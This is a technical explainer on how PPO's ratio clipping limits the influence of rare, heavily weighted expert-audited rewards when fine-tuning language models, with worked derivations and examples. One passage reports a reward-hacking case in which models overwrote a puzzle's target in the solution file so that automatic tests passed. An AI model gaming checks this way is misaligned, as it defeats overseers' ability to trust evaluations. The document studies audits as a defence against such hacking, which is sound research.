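# How PPO's ratio clipping limits the influence of rare, heavily weighted audited samples

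## What is a spot-checked reward, and how does PPO train on one?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later used PPO and close variants to fine-tune language models. The reward is usually easy to compute. When only an expert can tell a good output from a bad one, a trainer can use spot checks, in which experts examine a small random share of the outputs and the trainer scales up what they find so that the reward is correct on average.

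Scaling up gives a few samples very large weights. PPO's ratio clipping stops a sample from changing the model further once the probability of the sampled output has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction the reward reinforces. This limit is the same for heavy and light samples, so a scaled-up sample may influence the model less than the trainer intended. Whether it does depends on how the trainer turns spot checks into rewards and how PPO turns rewards into changes in the model.

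### Expert checks for one output in a hundred

Suppose a company trains a language model to summarise patient records. Each round of training produces several thousand summaries, and a physician needs 15 minutes to compare one with the record, so the company can pay for perhaps one comparison in a hundred. Each comparison is an audit, which is an expensive, trusted evaluation of a randomly chosen model output. The audit probability, q, is the chance that a given output is audited, here 0.01. Every summary also gets a cheap reward, an inexpensive score that may be wrong, such as one from a second language model acting as judge.

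Expert time is often scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe human labels as a bottleneck shared by the main methods of fine-tuning language models, because annotation is expensive and slow and annotators often disagree. Agents can still learn from sparse feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using human comparisons between pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

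Collecting labels in advance does not solve the problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. A system that learns from scores on its own answers keeps changing those answers, so people must keep scoring new ones. One remedy he suggested was to train an evaluator to predict the human ratings and have it score the system's answers while both continue to learn, so that people don't have to rate every answer.

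A model can learn to earn an automatic reward without doing the task. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle environment called Countdown-Code, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Some of the model's outputs overwrote the target in the solution file, and the automatic test passed. More data from the same test would not expose this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that if an automatic check accepts the same responses either way, the complete training record has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the check, which they get from audits.

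Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's essays, gives an early proposal for choosing which outputs the experts see. A person labels a random subset of the system's decisions, drawn only after the system has acted. As long as the system cannot predict the draw, the labelled decisions cannot differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on the labelled decisions must also behave well on the rest. Christiano thought the full procedure excessive for most uses and expected cheaper approximations to be enough, but he valued it as a limiting case that is robust and still affordable. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, he imagined sending each decision to a human with a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, while using a prediction of the human's feedback in place of the human every time.

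Experts label a randomly selected 1% of outputs. The trainer must still assign a reward to the other 99%, because reinforcement learning cannot proceed without one.

### Two ways to turn audits into rewards

Write g for the true reward of an output, the score an audit would reveal, and c for its cheap reward. Let Z equal 1 if the output receives an audit and 0 if it does not, so that Z equals 1 with probability q. In the plain design only audited outputs carry a reward:

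r = Z · g / q

In the corrected design every output gets its cheap reward, and an audited one also gets a scaled correction:

r = c + Z · (g − c) / q

Both have the right mean. Averaging over the audit draw replaces Z by q, which gives:

plain: E[r] = q · g / q = g

corrected: E[r] = c + q · (g − c) / q = c + (g − c) = g

Dividing by q is inverse-probability scaling, which Li and colleagues credit to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. In the corrected design c cancels, so the mean is right however inaccurate c is. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how well AI agents perform, with a prediction of the human label in place of c, and recommends it as the default whenever there is a budget for human labels. The conditions are mild and under the evaluator's control. The audit draws must be independent of one another and of the outputs'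 true quality, and the evaluator must fix the audit probabilities beforehand. These may differ between outputs, for example to check high-stakes cases more often, but none may be zero.

A bad summary that the cheap judge scores highly might have c = +1 and g = −1. With q = 0.01, its reward is 1 + (−2)/0.01 = −199 if it is audited and +1 if it is not. The mean is 0.01 × (−199) + 0.99 × 1 = −1, which is the true reward, although no single output receives it.

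| Output | c | g | Plain, audited | Plain, unaudited | Corrected, audited | Corrected, unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and the cheap judge agrees | +1 | +1 | +100 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Bad, but the cheap judge likes it | +1 | −1 | −100 | 0 | −199 | +1 |
| Good, but the cheap judge dislikes it | −1 | +1 | +100 | 0 | +199 | −1 |

The factor 1/q multiplies every non-zero reward in the plain design, so a trainer could drop it, take steps a hundred times as large and get the same result. In the corrected design, it sets how much an audited output counts relative to unaudited ones, which changing the step size cannot do.

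The designs also differ in how much variance the random choice of audits adds to the reward. With rewards of ±1 and q = 0.01, this variance is g²(1 − q)/q = 99 for every output in the plain design. In the corrected design it is (g − c)²(1 − q)/q, which is zero where the proxy reward c is right and 396 where it has the wrong sign. The corrected design therefore has a lower average variance if c is wrong on fewer than a quarter of outputs.

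Li and colleagues trained with the corrected design in Countdown-Code. They gave each passing output a reward of 1.2 and audited it with probability 0.28. They wanted cheating outputs to average −0.8, so a cheat caught by an audit received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94. With an audit probability of 0.01, the same formula would give −198.8.

Frankel and colleagues show that the variance of an unbiased estimate of this kind cannot fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels. Adding cheap labels does not lower the floor unless the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated. The noise seems to matter in practice too. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the corrected design brought cheating below 1% of outputs by the end of every run, but the resulting models scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on held-out problems than models trained with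 a deliberately biased rule. That rule used about as many audits but directed them at particular groups of outputs. These were three runs on one three-billion-parameter model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

### Why an unbiased reward gives an unbiased gradient

Seen as a probability distribution over outputs, the model is a policy, π, which assigns to each output y a probability π(y) that depends on the model's parameters. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible outputs. To increase it, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the parameters, written ∇. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y),

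∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient. Its last form is an average over the policy's own outputs, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled output, ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes that output more likely. The reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it.

With n sampled outputs, and sᵢ short for ∇log π(yᵢ), the estimate is (1/n) Σ rᵢ sᵢ. It is linear in the rewards: each enters once, multiplied by a vector that has nothing to do with the audit draw. Averaging over the draw therefore turns every rᵢ into gᵢ and leaves the rest alone:

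E[ (1/n) Σ rᵢ sᵢ ] = (1/n) Σ E[rᵢ] sᵢ = (1/n) Σ gᵢ sᵢ

The right-hand side is the gradient the trainer would have computed after auditing every output.

Suppose 100 summaries in a batch of 1,000 share a flaw that the cheap judge rewards (c = +1, g = −1), and are so alike that s is nearly the same vector for all of them. On average, one of the 100 is audited. It contributes −199s and the other 99 contribute +s each, so the total is −100s, exactly what 100 true rewards of −1 would give. About half of the audited summary's weight goes to cancelling the other 99, which push the model towards the flaw. In about 37% of batches (0.99 to the power of 100), no flawed summary is audited and the total is +100s. Batches with two or more such audits compensate, with totals of −300s and beyond. Training is therefore correct on average only if the heavily weighted samples keep their full weight.

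In practice, trainers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the raw reward and call the difference the advantage, A. Subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average gradient unchanged, because E[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero since probabilities always sum to one. With a baseline of zero, A for the audited summary is −199. Schulman and colleagues use a learned estimate of future reward as the baseline. Li and colleagues use a variant of PPO called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward. They prove that the corrected design still gives the same expected gradient as a full audit, since subtracting a mean is a linear operation.

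Other common steps are not linear, and they can shrink a heavy sample before ratio clipping has any effect. Many GRPO implementations divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. One huge reward inflates that standard deviation, which greatly reduces the reward's own advantage. Li and colleagues show that no advantage in a group of eight outputs can then exceed 2.47 in magnitude. In one of their cases, where audits caught one cheat out of four in such a group, the reward of −5.94 became an advantage of −2.42, and the three uncaught cheats received positive advantages. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from ratio clipping, shortens any gradient longer than a set length. Either can make the average change in the parameters differ from the change a full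 audit would produce. All worked examples therefore use plain gradient ascent, without adaptive optimisers, reward normalisation or gradient-norm clipping, to isolate the effect of ratio clipping.

### One iteration of PPO

The simplest way to use the policy gradient is to sample a batch of outputs, take one gradient step (one change of the model's parameters) and sample again. Generating outputs takes a lot of computation, so Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to let a trainer take many steps on each batch. Reusing batches is even more useful when audits are scarce, because each expert verdict can inform several steps.

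At the start of an iteration, the trainer freezes the current policy as π₀ and uses it to generate a batch of, say, 1,000 outputs. It stores each output with its probability under π₀. The cheap judge scores every output, and the trainer sends about ten, chosen at random, to the experts. Once the experts return their verdicts, the trainer computes the rewards with one of the two formulas, and then the advantages. The advantages stay fixed for the rest of the iteration, so an audited output with A = −199 keeps that value however much the policy changes.

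The trainer then shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches, for example four of 250 outputs, and takes one gradient step on each. One pass over the whole batch is an epoch. Four epochs make sixteen gradient steps, and every output takes part in four of them. With q = 0.01, a minibatch of 250 holds 2.5 audited outputs on average, and about 8% of minibatches hold none. After the last epoch, the trainer discards the batch, the updated policy becomes the new π₀, and the cycle starts again.

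The number of steps per batch varies widely. Li and colleagues took a single step per batch in one of their two environments and two in the other.

### The clipped objective

After the first gradient step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. PPO keeps track of the difference through the probability ratio,

ρ = π(y) / π₀(y)

which equals 1 when the batch is fresh, rises above 1 as an output becomes more likely and falls below 1 as it becomes less likely. A language model builds its outputs from tokens (words or pieces of words), and implementations commonly compute a separate ratio for each token. The definition is the same, with the probability of the token given the text before it in place of π(y).

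With the ratio the trainer can write down a surrogate objective, a quantity to maximise on the fixed batch in place of the expected reward itself:

average over the batch of ρ · A

The ratio ρ corrects for sampling the outputs from π₀ instead of the current policy. The average of ρ · A over all possible outputs, weighted by π₀(y), equals the average of A under the current policy. But a real batch contains only a few of those outputs, and nothing in the objective stops the policy from moving too far to fit them. For example, if an output with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.001 when it was sampled, its term keeps growing in proportion to ρ until the output's probability reaches 1 and ρ reaches 1,000. After many training steps on the same batch, the policy can put nearly all its probability on a few outputs that happened to score well.

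Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping to prevent this. They report that repeated steps on the ordinary policy-gradient objective often led to "destructively large policy updates", and they expected the same of the unconstrained surrogate. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dealt with the problem by maximising the surrogate under a hard limit on how far the new policy may diverge from the old one. It worked, but it was complicated to implement, and it did not suit networks that use dropout (random switching-off of units during training) or that share parameters between the policy and the baseline. PPO puts the restraint into the objective itself:

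average over the batch of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The function clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns ρ when ρ is inside the clipping band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the nearer edge of the band otherwise. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipped term is constant outside the band, so once an output's ratio has passed the edge in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which makes it a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. It ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would have improved the score, and still counts the change in full when it makes the score worse.

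To test clipping, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds for each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, which was below zero because training did much worse than random behaviour on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best of several versions that penalised divergence from the old policy reached 0.74. These results are good evidence for clipping as a safeguard when a trainer takes many steps on one batch. They have little bearing on audited rewards, because none of the seven tasks had a few random samples that each stood in for a hundred others.

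The clip function acts on ρ, not on A. An advantage of −199 enters the objective at full size, and the band around its ratio is no wider than the band for an advantage of +1. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step on a fresh batch, because every ratio then equals 1, which is inside the band, and the gradient of ρ · A is the ordinary policy gradient, A ∇log π(y). The audited summary therefore has its full weight of 199 on that step. Clipping can reduce its influence only on later steps, once earlier ones have moved its ratio.

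## What does clipping limit for a single sample?

From the second gradient step on, a sample's influence depends on the sign of its advantage and on how far its ratio has moved. Let L = 1 − ε and U = 1 + ε be the edges of the clipping band (0.8 and 1.2 in the examples), and let s be ∇log π(y), as before. The gradient of ρ is ρs, so a sample contributes ρAs to the gradient while its term in the objective is ρA, and nothing once clipping makes that term constant. The table covers every case, with numbers for audited outputs in the plain design, where A is +100 or −100.

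| | Ratio below the band (example: 0.7) | Ratio inside the band (example: 1) | Ratio above the band (example: 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | ρAs (+70s) | ρAs (+100s) | **0 (clipped)** |
| Negative advantage | **0 (clipped)** | ρAs (−100s) | ρAs (−130s) |

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the ratio both scales the gradient and determines whether clipping removes it entirely. Inside the clipping band, the ratio scales the gradient only mildly, by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

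Both zeros are in cells where the policy has already moved past the edge of the band in the direction the advantage favours. A ratio outside the band does not always make the gradient zero, as *ProAS* (2026) notes in its derivation. If other samples have made a good output less likely, its ratio may fall to 0.7, but its gradient still acts to raise its probability with nearly full weight. The minimum in PPO's objective preserves this gradient. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum, so that any ratio outside the band stopped the gradient, and training failed on all of their simulated-robot tasks. In the bottom right cell, the gradient keeps growing with the ratio. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies this as the one unbounded case, and it matters when comparing penalties with bonuses.

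### The same band for every advantage

A single formula contains all six cells. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of training with error-prone automatic checks, write a sample's term in the clipped objective as

ℓ(ρ, A) = ρA − A⁺(ρ − U)⁺ − A⁻(L − ρ)⁺

where x⁺ = max(x, 0) and A⁻ = max(−A, 0). The first term is the unclipped surrogate. The second removes the credit for raising the ratio above U when the advantage is positive, and the third removes the credit for lowering it below L when the advantage is negative. For the audited summary with A = −199, a ratio of 0.7 gives ρA = −139.3. The third term subtracts 199 × 0.1 = 19.9, which leaves −159.2. At a ratio of 0.5 the sum is −99.5 − 59.7, again −159.2. Between 0.7 and 0.5 the objective is flat, so the sample's gradient is zero.

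The advantage multiplies every term in this formula, but L and U do not depend on it. Plesner and colleagues used unequal edges, 0.8 and 1.28, in their experiments, and the identity holds for any pair. The trainer fixes the edges before seeing any reward.

The size of the advantage also sets how strongly the sample pushes the policy while it is active and how much the objective can gain from it. Moving the ratio from 1 to the favoured edge adds ε · |A| to the objective. With ε = 0.2, that is 20 for an advantage of 100 and 0.2 for an advantage of 1. The larger advantage brings the ratio to the edge sooner, but it does not move the edge.

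In *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Chen, Peng and Zhang (2018) noticed this soon after PPO appeared and considered it a flaw. They call a situation important if its advantage is large in magnitude, because changing the policy there promises the largest improvement. When a trainer makes several passes over a batch, the ratios of important samples cross the clipping edge early and their updates vanish, while samples with small advantages stay inside the band and keep receiving updates. They conclude that the less important samples tend to get more updates than the important ones. They were considering the ordinary differences in advantage that occur in games and simulated robots. Inverse-probability scaling with q = 0.01 deliberately creates much larger differences, so their argument applies more strongly to audits.

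### The first step can overshoot

PPO checks each ratio only before each step. On a fresh batch, every sample starts in the middle column of the table. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the size of the first step depends on how steep the objective is, and that the clipping rule doesn't prevent this step from moving the policy arbitrarily far outside the band. Scaling an audited reward by 100 makes the objective 100 times steeper in that sample's direction.

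A policy that chooses between two answers shows how large the jump can be. The policy gives the answers scores z₁ and z₂ and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(y₁) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

With both scores at 0, each answer has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of log π(y₁) with respect to the two scores is (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the trainer samples y₁, finds A = 100 and takes a step of size 0.01. The scores change by 0.01 × 100 × (0.5, −0.5), to 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of y₁ rises to 0.731, and its ratio rises from 1 to about 1.46. Clipping at 1.2 did not limit this step, because the trainer computed the gradient while the ratio was still 1.

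With A = −100, the same step would take the ratio to 0.54. With A = 1, the step would take the ratio to 1.005, and it would need about 41 such steps to reach the edge of the band. In this example, any advantage larger than about 41 in magnitude moves the ratio outside the band on the first step.

For a sample acting alone, the first step changes the ratio by roughly

η · A · ‖s‖²

where η is the step size and ‖s‖² is the squared length of s. In the example this is 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5, close to the actual 0.46. A trainer can prevent overshooting with a smaller step size, but then the unaudited samples hardly move. If the step is small enough to keep an advantage of 100 within the 20% band, a comparable sample with an advantage of 1 moves by at most about 0.2%. In practice the objective averages over a minibatch, so with 250 outputs each sample's share of the step is 250 times smaller than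 if it were alone. This makes overshooting less likely at a given step size. The hundredfold difference between the two kinds of sample remains.

When a step pushes an audited sample's ratio past the clipping limit, the sample still contributes to that step with its full advantage. Clipping sets its gradient to zero only on later steps with the same batch. If the trainer collects a new batch after every step, there are no later steps, so clipping never takes effect even though it is in the code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out this possibility, which applies to the environment in which Li and colleagues took one step per batch.

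The ratios on a fresh batch equal 1 only if the trainer computes both probabilities in the same way. Training setups for large language models often use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two such programs running a 30-billion-parameter model with identical parameters. The probabilities differed slightly, and for rare tokens the ratios varied widely. A few tokens of an audited response could therefore lie outside the band before training on it begins. The examples here assume that both probabilities come from the same computation, so every initial ratio is exactly 1.

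Reward clipping is easy to confuse with ratio clipping, but unlike ratio clipping, it caps A. Engstrom and colleagues list it among the details that a standard PPO implementation adds to the published algorithm. It limits every reward to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. With the wider range, the audited reward of −199 would become −10. The flawed summary would then have a mean reward of 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.89 instead of −1, and training would favour the flaw from the first step. A trainer who scales rewards by 1/q has to switch reward clipping off before ratio clipping becomes relevant.

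### Ratios that stay outside the band

Clipping changes the number that enters the objective, but the policy keeps the probability it has reached. Because the objective is flat beyond the edge, a clipped sample has no gradient that would bring its ratio back. In the two-answer example, the ratio stays at 1.46 unless something else moves it. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the lack of a corrective gradient as the reason PPO fails to keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch.

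Other samples can move it, because all outputs share the same parameters. Wang and colleagues proved when this makes matters worse. Let G be the gradient of the whole clipped objective at the current parameters. A small step along G changes the ratio of a clipped sample in proportion to the dot product G · ∇ρ. If

A · (G · ∇ρ) > 0

then a sufficiently small step pushes the ratio further out of the band. The clipped sample adds nothing to G, so the sign depends on the rest of the batch. An active sample with a similar direction s and an advantage of the same sign pushes the ratio outwards, and one with a similar direction and an advantage of the opposite sign pushes it back.

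The two reward designs differ in what happens to an audited summary once its ratio falls below the clipping band. Suppose the summary has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.7. In the plain design with a baseline of zero, unaudited summaries with the same flaw have a reward of 0 and contribute no gradient. A second audited summary with the flaw might still have a ratio of 0.9, and its reward of −100 would push the first summary's ratio further down. In the corrected design, each unaudited summary with the flaw has an advantage of +1. Clipping doesn't remove the gradient from a positive advantage below the band, so these summaries raise the ratio again, and this effect becomes important over repeated passes.

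Wang and colleagues name momentum as another cause. Many optimisers add a share of earlier gradients to each new one. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, nine-tenths of an audited sample's first gradient is applied again on the second step, even if clipping has set the sample's new gradient to zero.

They also measured how often this happens on six simulated-robot tasks with ε = 0.2. Among one million samples, their condition for an outward push held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the band at the end of an iteration. This count includes ratios on the unfavourable side, so not all of these samples had lost their gradient. The largest ratio on every task exceeded 4, although the band's upper edge was 1.2.

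Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern on a simulated humanoid and other tasks. They compared a standard PPO implementation, a stripped-down version with only the core algorithm, and TRPO. Under all three, the largest ratios went outside the clipping range, but the average divergence between successive policies stayed small. A policy can therefore change little on average while the probabilities of a few sampled actions change a lot, and with audits, those few may be the samples that matter most.

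The two groups disagree about how much clipping contributes to PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to the added implementation details. Wang and colleagues accept that clipping does not enforce the band, but when they widened the band to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios grew much larger and training failed on every task. Clipping thus seems to restrain the policy as a whole, though it does not guarantee that any one sample's ratio stays within the band.

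The number of passes over each batch also affects whether ratios leave the band. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with ε = 0.2. The ratios regularly left the band with ten epochs per batch but stayed inside it with one. The hopper performed worse with one epoch, which they attribute to a poorly trained baseline. The rewards were ordinary, though, and a sample whose advantage is a hundred times larger than its neighbours' may leave the band even with one epoch.

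These measurements establish that ratios leave the band under common settings. They all come from small networks controlling simulated bodies, in experiments without audits. They don't show how far an audited response would move in a language model, partly because a response has more than one ratio.

### Tokens and whole responses

Trainers usually clip each token's ratio separately while giving the whole response one advantage. Plesner and colleagues train in this way. For a response of T tokens, the gradient is

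(A / T) · Σ Mₜ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier text)

where ρₜ is the ratio of token t, and Mₜ is 0 if that token is clipped and 1 otherwise. The "sample" in the table of cases is then a single token. On the first step every Mₜ is 1 and all tokens share the same multiplier. Later, some tokens of an audited response switch off while others continue with the full advantage.

Suppose the audited summary gives a patient's dose as 50 mg and the record has 5 mg. When the model sampled the summary, the token for the wrong dose had a probability of 0.30, and the word "of" in the same sentence had a probability of 0.99. If the first step lowers each token's logit by 0.5, the probability of the wrong dose falls to 0.21, a ratio of 0.69, and clipping removes this token's gradient. The probability of "of" falls only to 0.98, a ratio of 0.99, so this token still receives the full advantage of −199 on the next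 step. That step therefore penalizes a harmless word but not the dose the expert objected to. If the wrong dose had also started at a probability of 0.99, neither token would have been clipped.

Qi and colleagues give a more extreme comparison. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far outside the band, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the band, but the model now chooses something else in a fifth of cases. They therefore consider ratio clipping unsuitable for large vocabularies. They also cite earlier observations that tokens important for exploration or reasoning often start with low probabilities, so clipping affects them most.

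When the advantage is positive, many tokens can never be clipped. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, cannot reach the ratio of 1.2 at which clipping begins. An audited bonus keeps its full advantage on these tokens for as long as the trainer reuses the batch, but it can raise their probabilities only a little because the model already chooses them most of the time.

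The 20% limit also applies to each token, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 0.9, all are inside the band and none is clipped, but the response's ratio is 0.9 to the power of 100, making it about 38,000 times less likely than before. An audited penalty can therefore suppress a particular response almost completely despite token-level clipping. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to equal limits for all tokens because a change in an early token alters the context of everything after it, and many small changes add up along the response.

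The alternative is to make one decision for the whole response. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO known as GSPO, clips entire responses. It does not use the raw product of the token ratios, which would leave the band almost immediately in a long text. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, GSPO takes their geometric mean,

(ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

and every token then shares this factor and one clipping decision.

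In an audited response of 100 tokens with a negative advantage, three tokens might have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 97 a ratio of 0.99. Token-level clipping at 0.8 removes the gradient from the three tokens and keeps it for the 97. GSPO instead clips the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 0.97 here. With an edge at 0.8, it keeps the gradient for the entire response, including the three tokens that have already halved in probability. With an edge at 0.98, it removes the gradient from the entire response, including the 97 tokens that have moved by only 1%. The probability of a wrong dose in a long summary could therefore fall much further under GSPO than under token-level clipping before its gradient stopped, provided the rest of the text had barely moved and the band was not too narrow. *HISPO* criticises this feature of GSPO, which treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit.

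*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, and interprets this as a sign that gradients weighted token by token are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which part of GSPO matters by removing the multiplication by the sequence ratio, leaving only the decision whether to drop each response. On mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, the learning curves with and without the multiplication mostly overlapped. This is preliminary evidence, from one model, that whether a response is dropped matters more than how the ratio scales it.

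Neither result shows that dropping audited responses is harmless. If every response has a reward of similar quality, a trainer can lose many of them and learn the same thing from the rest. But in a batch of 1,000 outputs with q = 0.01, experts review only about ten, so clipping one entire audited response removes about a tenth of the experts' findings from the next gradient step.

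## Does the average update still match the true reward?

Scaling audited rewards by 1/q gives the right average gradient because the ordinary policy gradient is linear in the rewards. Clipping removes this linearity because whether a sample keeps its gradient depends on the sign of its advantage, which an audit can change. The flawed summary has an advantage of +1 if nobody audits it and −199 if an expert does. At a ratio of 0.7, clipping keeps its gradient in the first case and removes it in the second.

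### Averaging over the audit draw

Hold the policy fixed, so that each output has a definite ratio ρ, and average the formula for one sample's clipped objective over the random audit:

E[ℓ] = ρE[A] − E[A⁺](ρ − U)⁺ − E[A⁻](L − ρ)⁺

Inside the clipping band, the last two terms are zero and the slope in ρ is E[A], the true mean, however much A differs between audited and unaudited cases. The average gradient is therefore still correct for every sample whose ratio is in the band, which includes every sample in a fresh batch. Outside the band, the slope also depends on E[A⁺] or E[A⁻], the average sizes of the positive and negative parts of A. Inverse-probability scaling preserves the difference between these two averages but can make both larger.

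For the flawed summary, with q = 0.01, the averages are:

- E[A] = −1.99 + 0.99 = −1
- E[A⁺] = 0.99
- E[A⁻] = 1.99

The slope is −1 inside the band, +0.99 below 0.8 (−1 + 1.99), and −1.99 above 1.2 (−1 − 0.99). If experts audited every output, A would always be −1, so the slope would be 0 below 0.8 and −1 everywhere else.

The +0.99 is the cheap reward left after clipping removes the audited penalty. Suppose earlier steps have moved 100 nearly identical flawed summaries to a ratio of 0.7, and one of them was audited. The audited summary contributes nothing and the other 99 contribute +0.7s each, a total of +69.3s, which makes the flaw more likely. The total would be −70s without clipping, and zero with clipping if all 100 summaries were audited.

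This push ends at the edge of the band, because the slope is −1 again once the ratio is back above 0.8. The average objective for the flawed summary therefore peaks at exactly 0.8, whereas with a full audit it would be flat below 0.8. On average, random audits thus add a pull towards the band that PPO otherwise lacks. This pull helps keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch, but it also works against reducing the flawed summary's probability by more than 20% per batch.

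### The pull depends on mixed signs

The size of the extra pull has a simple general form. Since E[A⁺] − E[A⁻] always equals E[A], random audits raise both averages above their full-audit values by the same amount,

Δ = (E|A| − |E[A]|) / 2

and the average objective becomes

E[ℓ(ρ, A)] = ℓ(ρ, E[A]) − Δ · D(ρ), where D(ρ) = (ρ − U)⁺ + (L − ρ)⁺

The first term is the clipped objective that a full audit would give. D(ρ) is the distance from the ratio to the band, so the second term is a penalty that grows steadily as the ratio moves away. If A has the same sign whether or not an audit takes place, E|A| equals |E[A]| and Δ is zero, however much A's size varies.

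The table gives the slopes for q = 0.01 and a baseline of zero, with the full-audit value in brackets where it differs.

| Design and output | Δ | Below 0.8 | Inside the band | Above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected; bad, but the cheap judge likes it | 0.99 | +0.99 (0) | −1 | −1.99 (−1) |
| Corrected; good, but the cheap judge dislikes it | 0.99 | +1.99 (+1) | +1 | −0.99 (0) |
| Corrected; good, and the cheap judge agrees | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
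| Plain; bad | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain; good | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In the plain design, unaudited outputs have an advantage of zero, so auditing never flips the sign of an output's advantage, and the average clipped objective equals that of a full audit. If a baseline of 0.5 is subtracted, a good output has an advantage of 99.5 if audited and −0.5 if not, and Δ rises to 0.495. Most trainers subtract a baseline, so the pull will usually be present in both designs.

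For the flawed summary in the corrected design, Δ equals 1 − q, where q is the fraction of outputs that experts audit. Making audits rarer therefore increases Δ, but never beyond 1. It is 0.5 when experts audit half the outputs and 0.99 when they audit one in a hundred. The audited sample's weight grows without limit as q falls, but clipping removes that weight when the probability ratio is below the band, and the remaining cheap reward keeps its ordinary size.

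The formula holds the policy fixed, and with a baseline of zero it gives the exact average for each step in the first epoch. An output in the third of four minibatches may already have left the band, but only because of steps taken on other outputs. Experts audit each output independently, so its ratio ρ at that point is unrelated to its own audit. From the second epoch on, ρ depends partly on the output's own reward, so averaging over A while holding ρ fixed is no longer valid. The direction of training over many steps needs a separate calculation.

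### The same pull from faulty automatic checks

Plesner and colleagues derived a parallel result for a different kind of randomness. Their model wrote short Python programs, and unit tests supplied the reward. To imitate a faulty check, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of responses to one prompt with probability p. Because GRPO measures each response against its group, the reversal turns every advantage A in the group into −A. If A′ is the advantage after this noise, the average clipped objective is

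E[ℓ(ρ, A′)] = (1 − 2p) · ℓ(ρ, A) − p|A| · D(ρ)

When p = 1/2, the first term is zero, so the average gradient is zero inside the band and points back towards the band from outside.

Their noise differs from random audits in three ways. A reversal flips the advantage's sign but keeps its size, whereas an audit of the flawed summary changes both, from +1 to −199. Reversals multiply the mean advantage by 1 − 2p, while audits leave it unchanged. A reversal also affects a whole group at once, but each audit is drawn separately.

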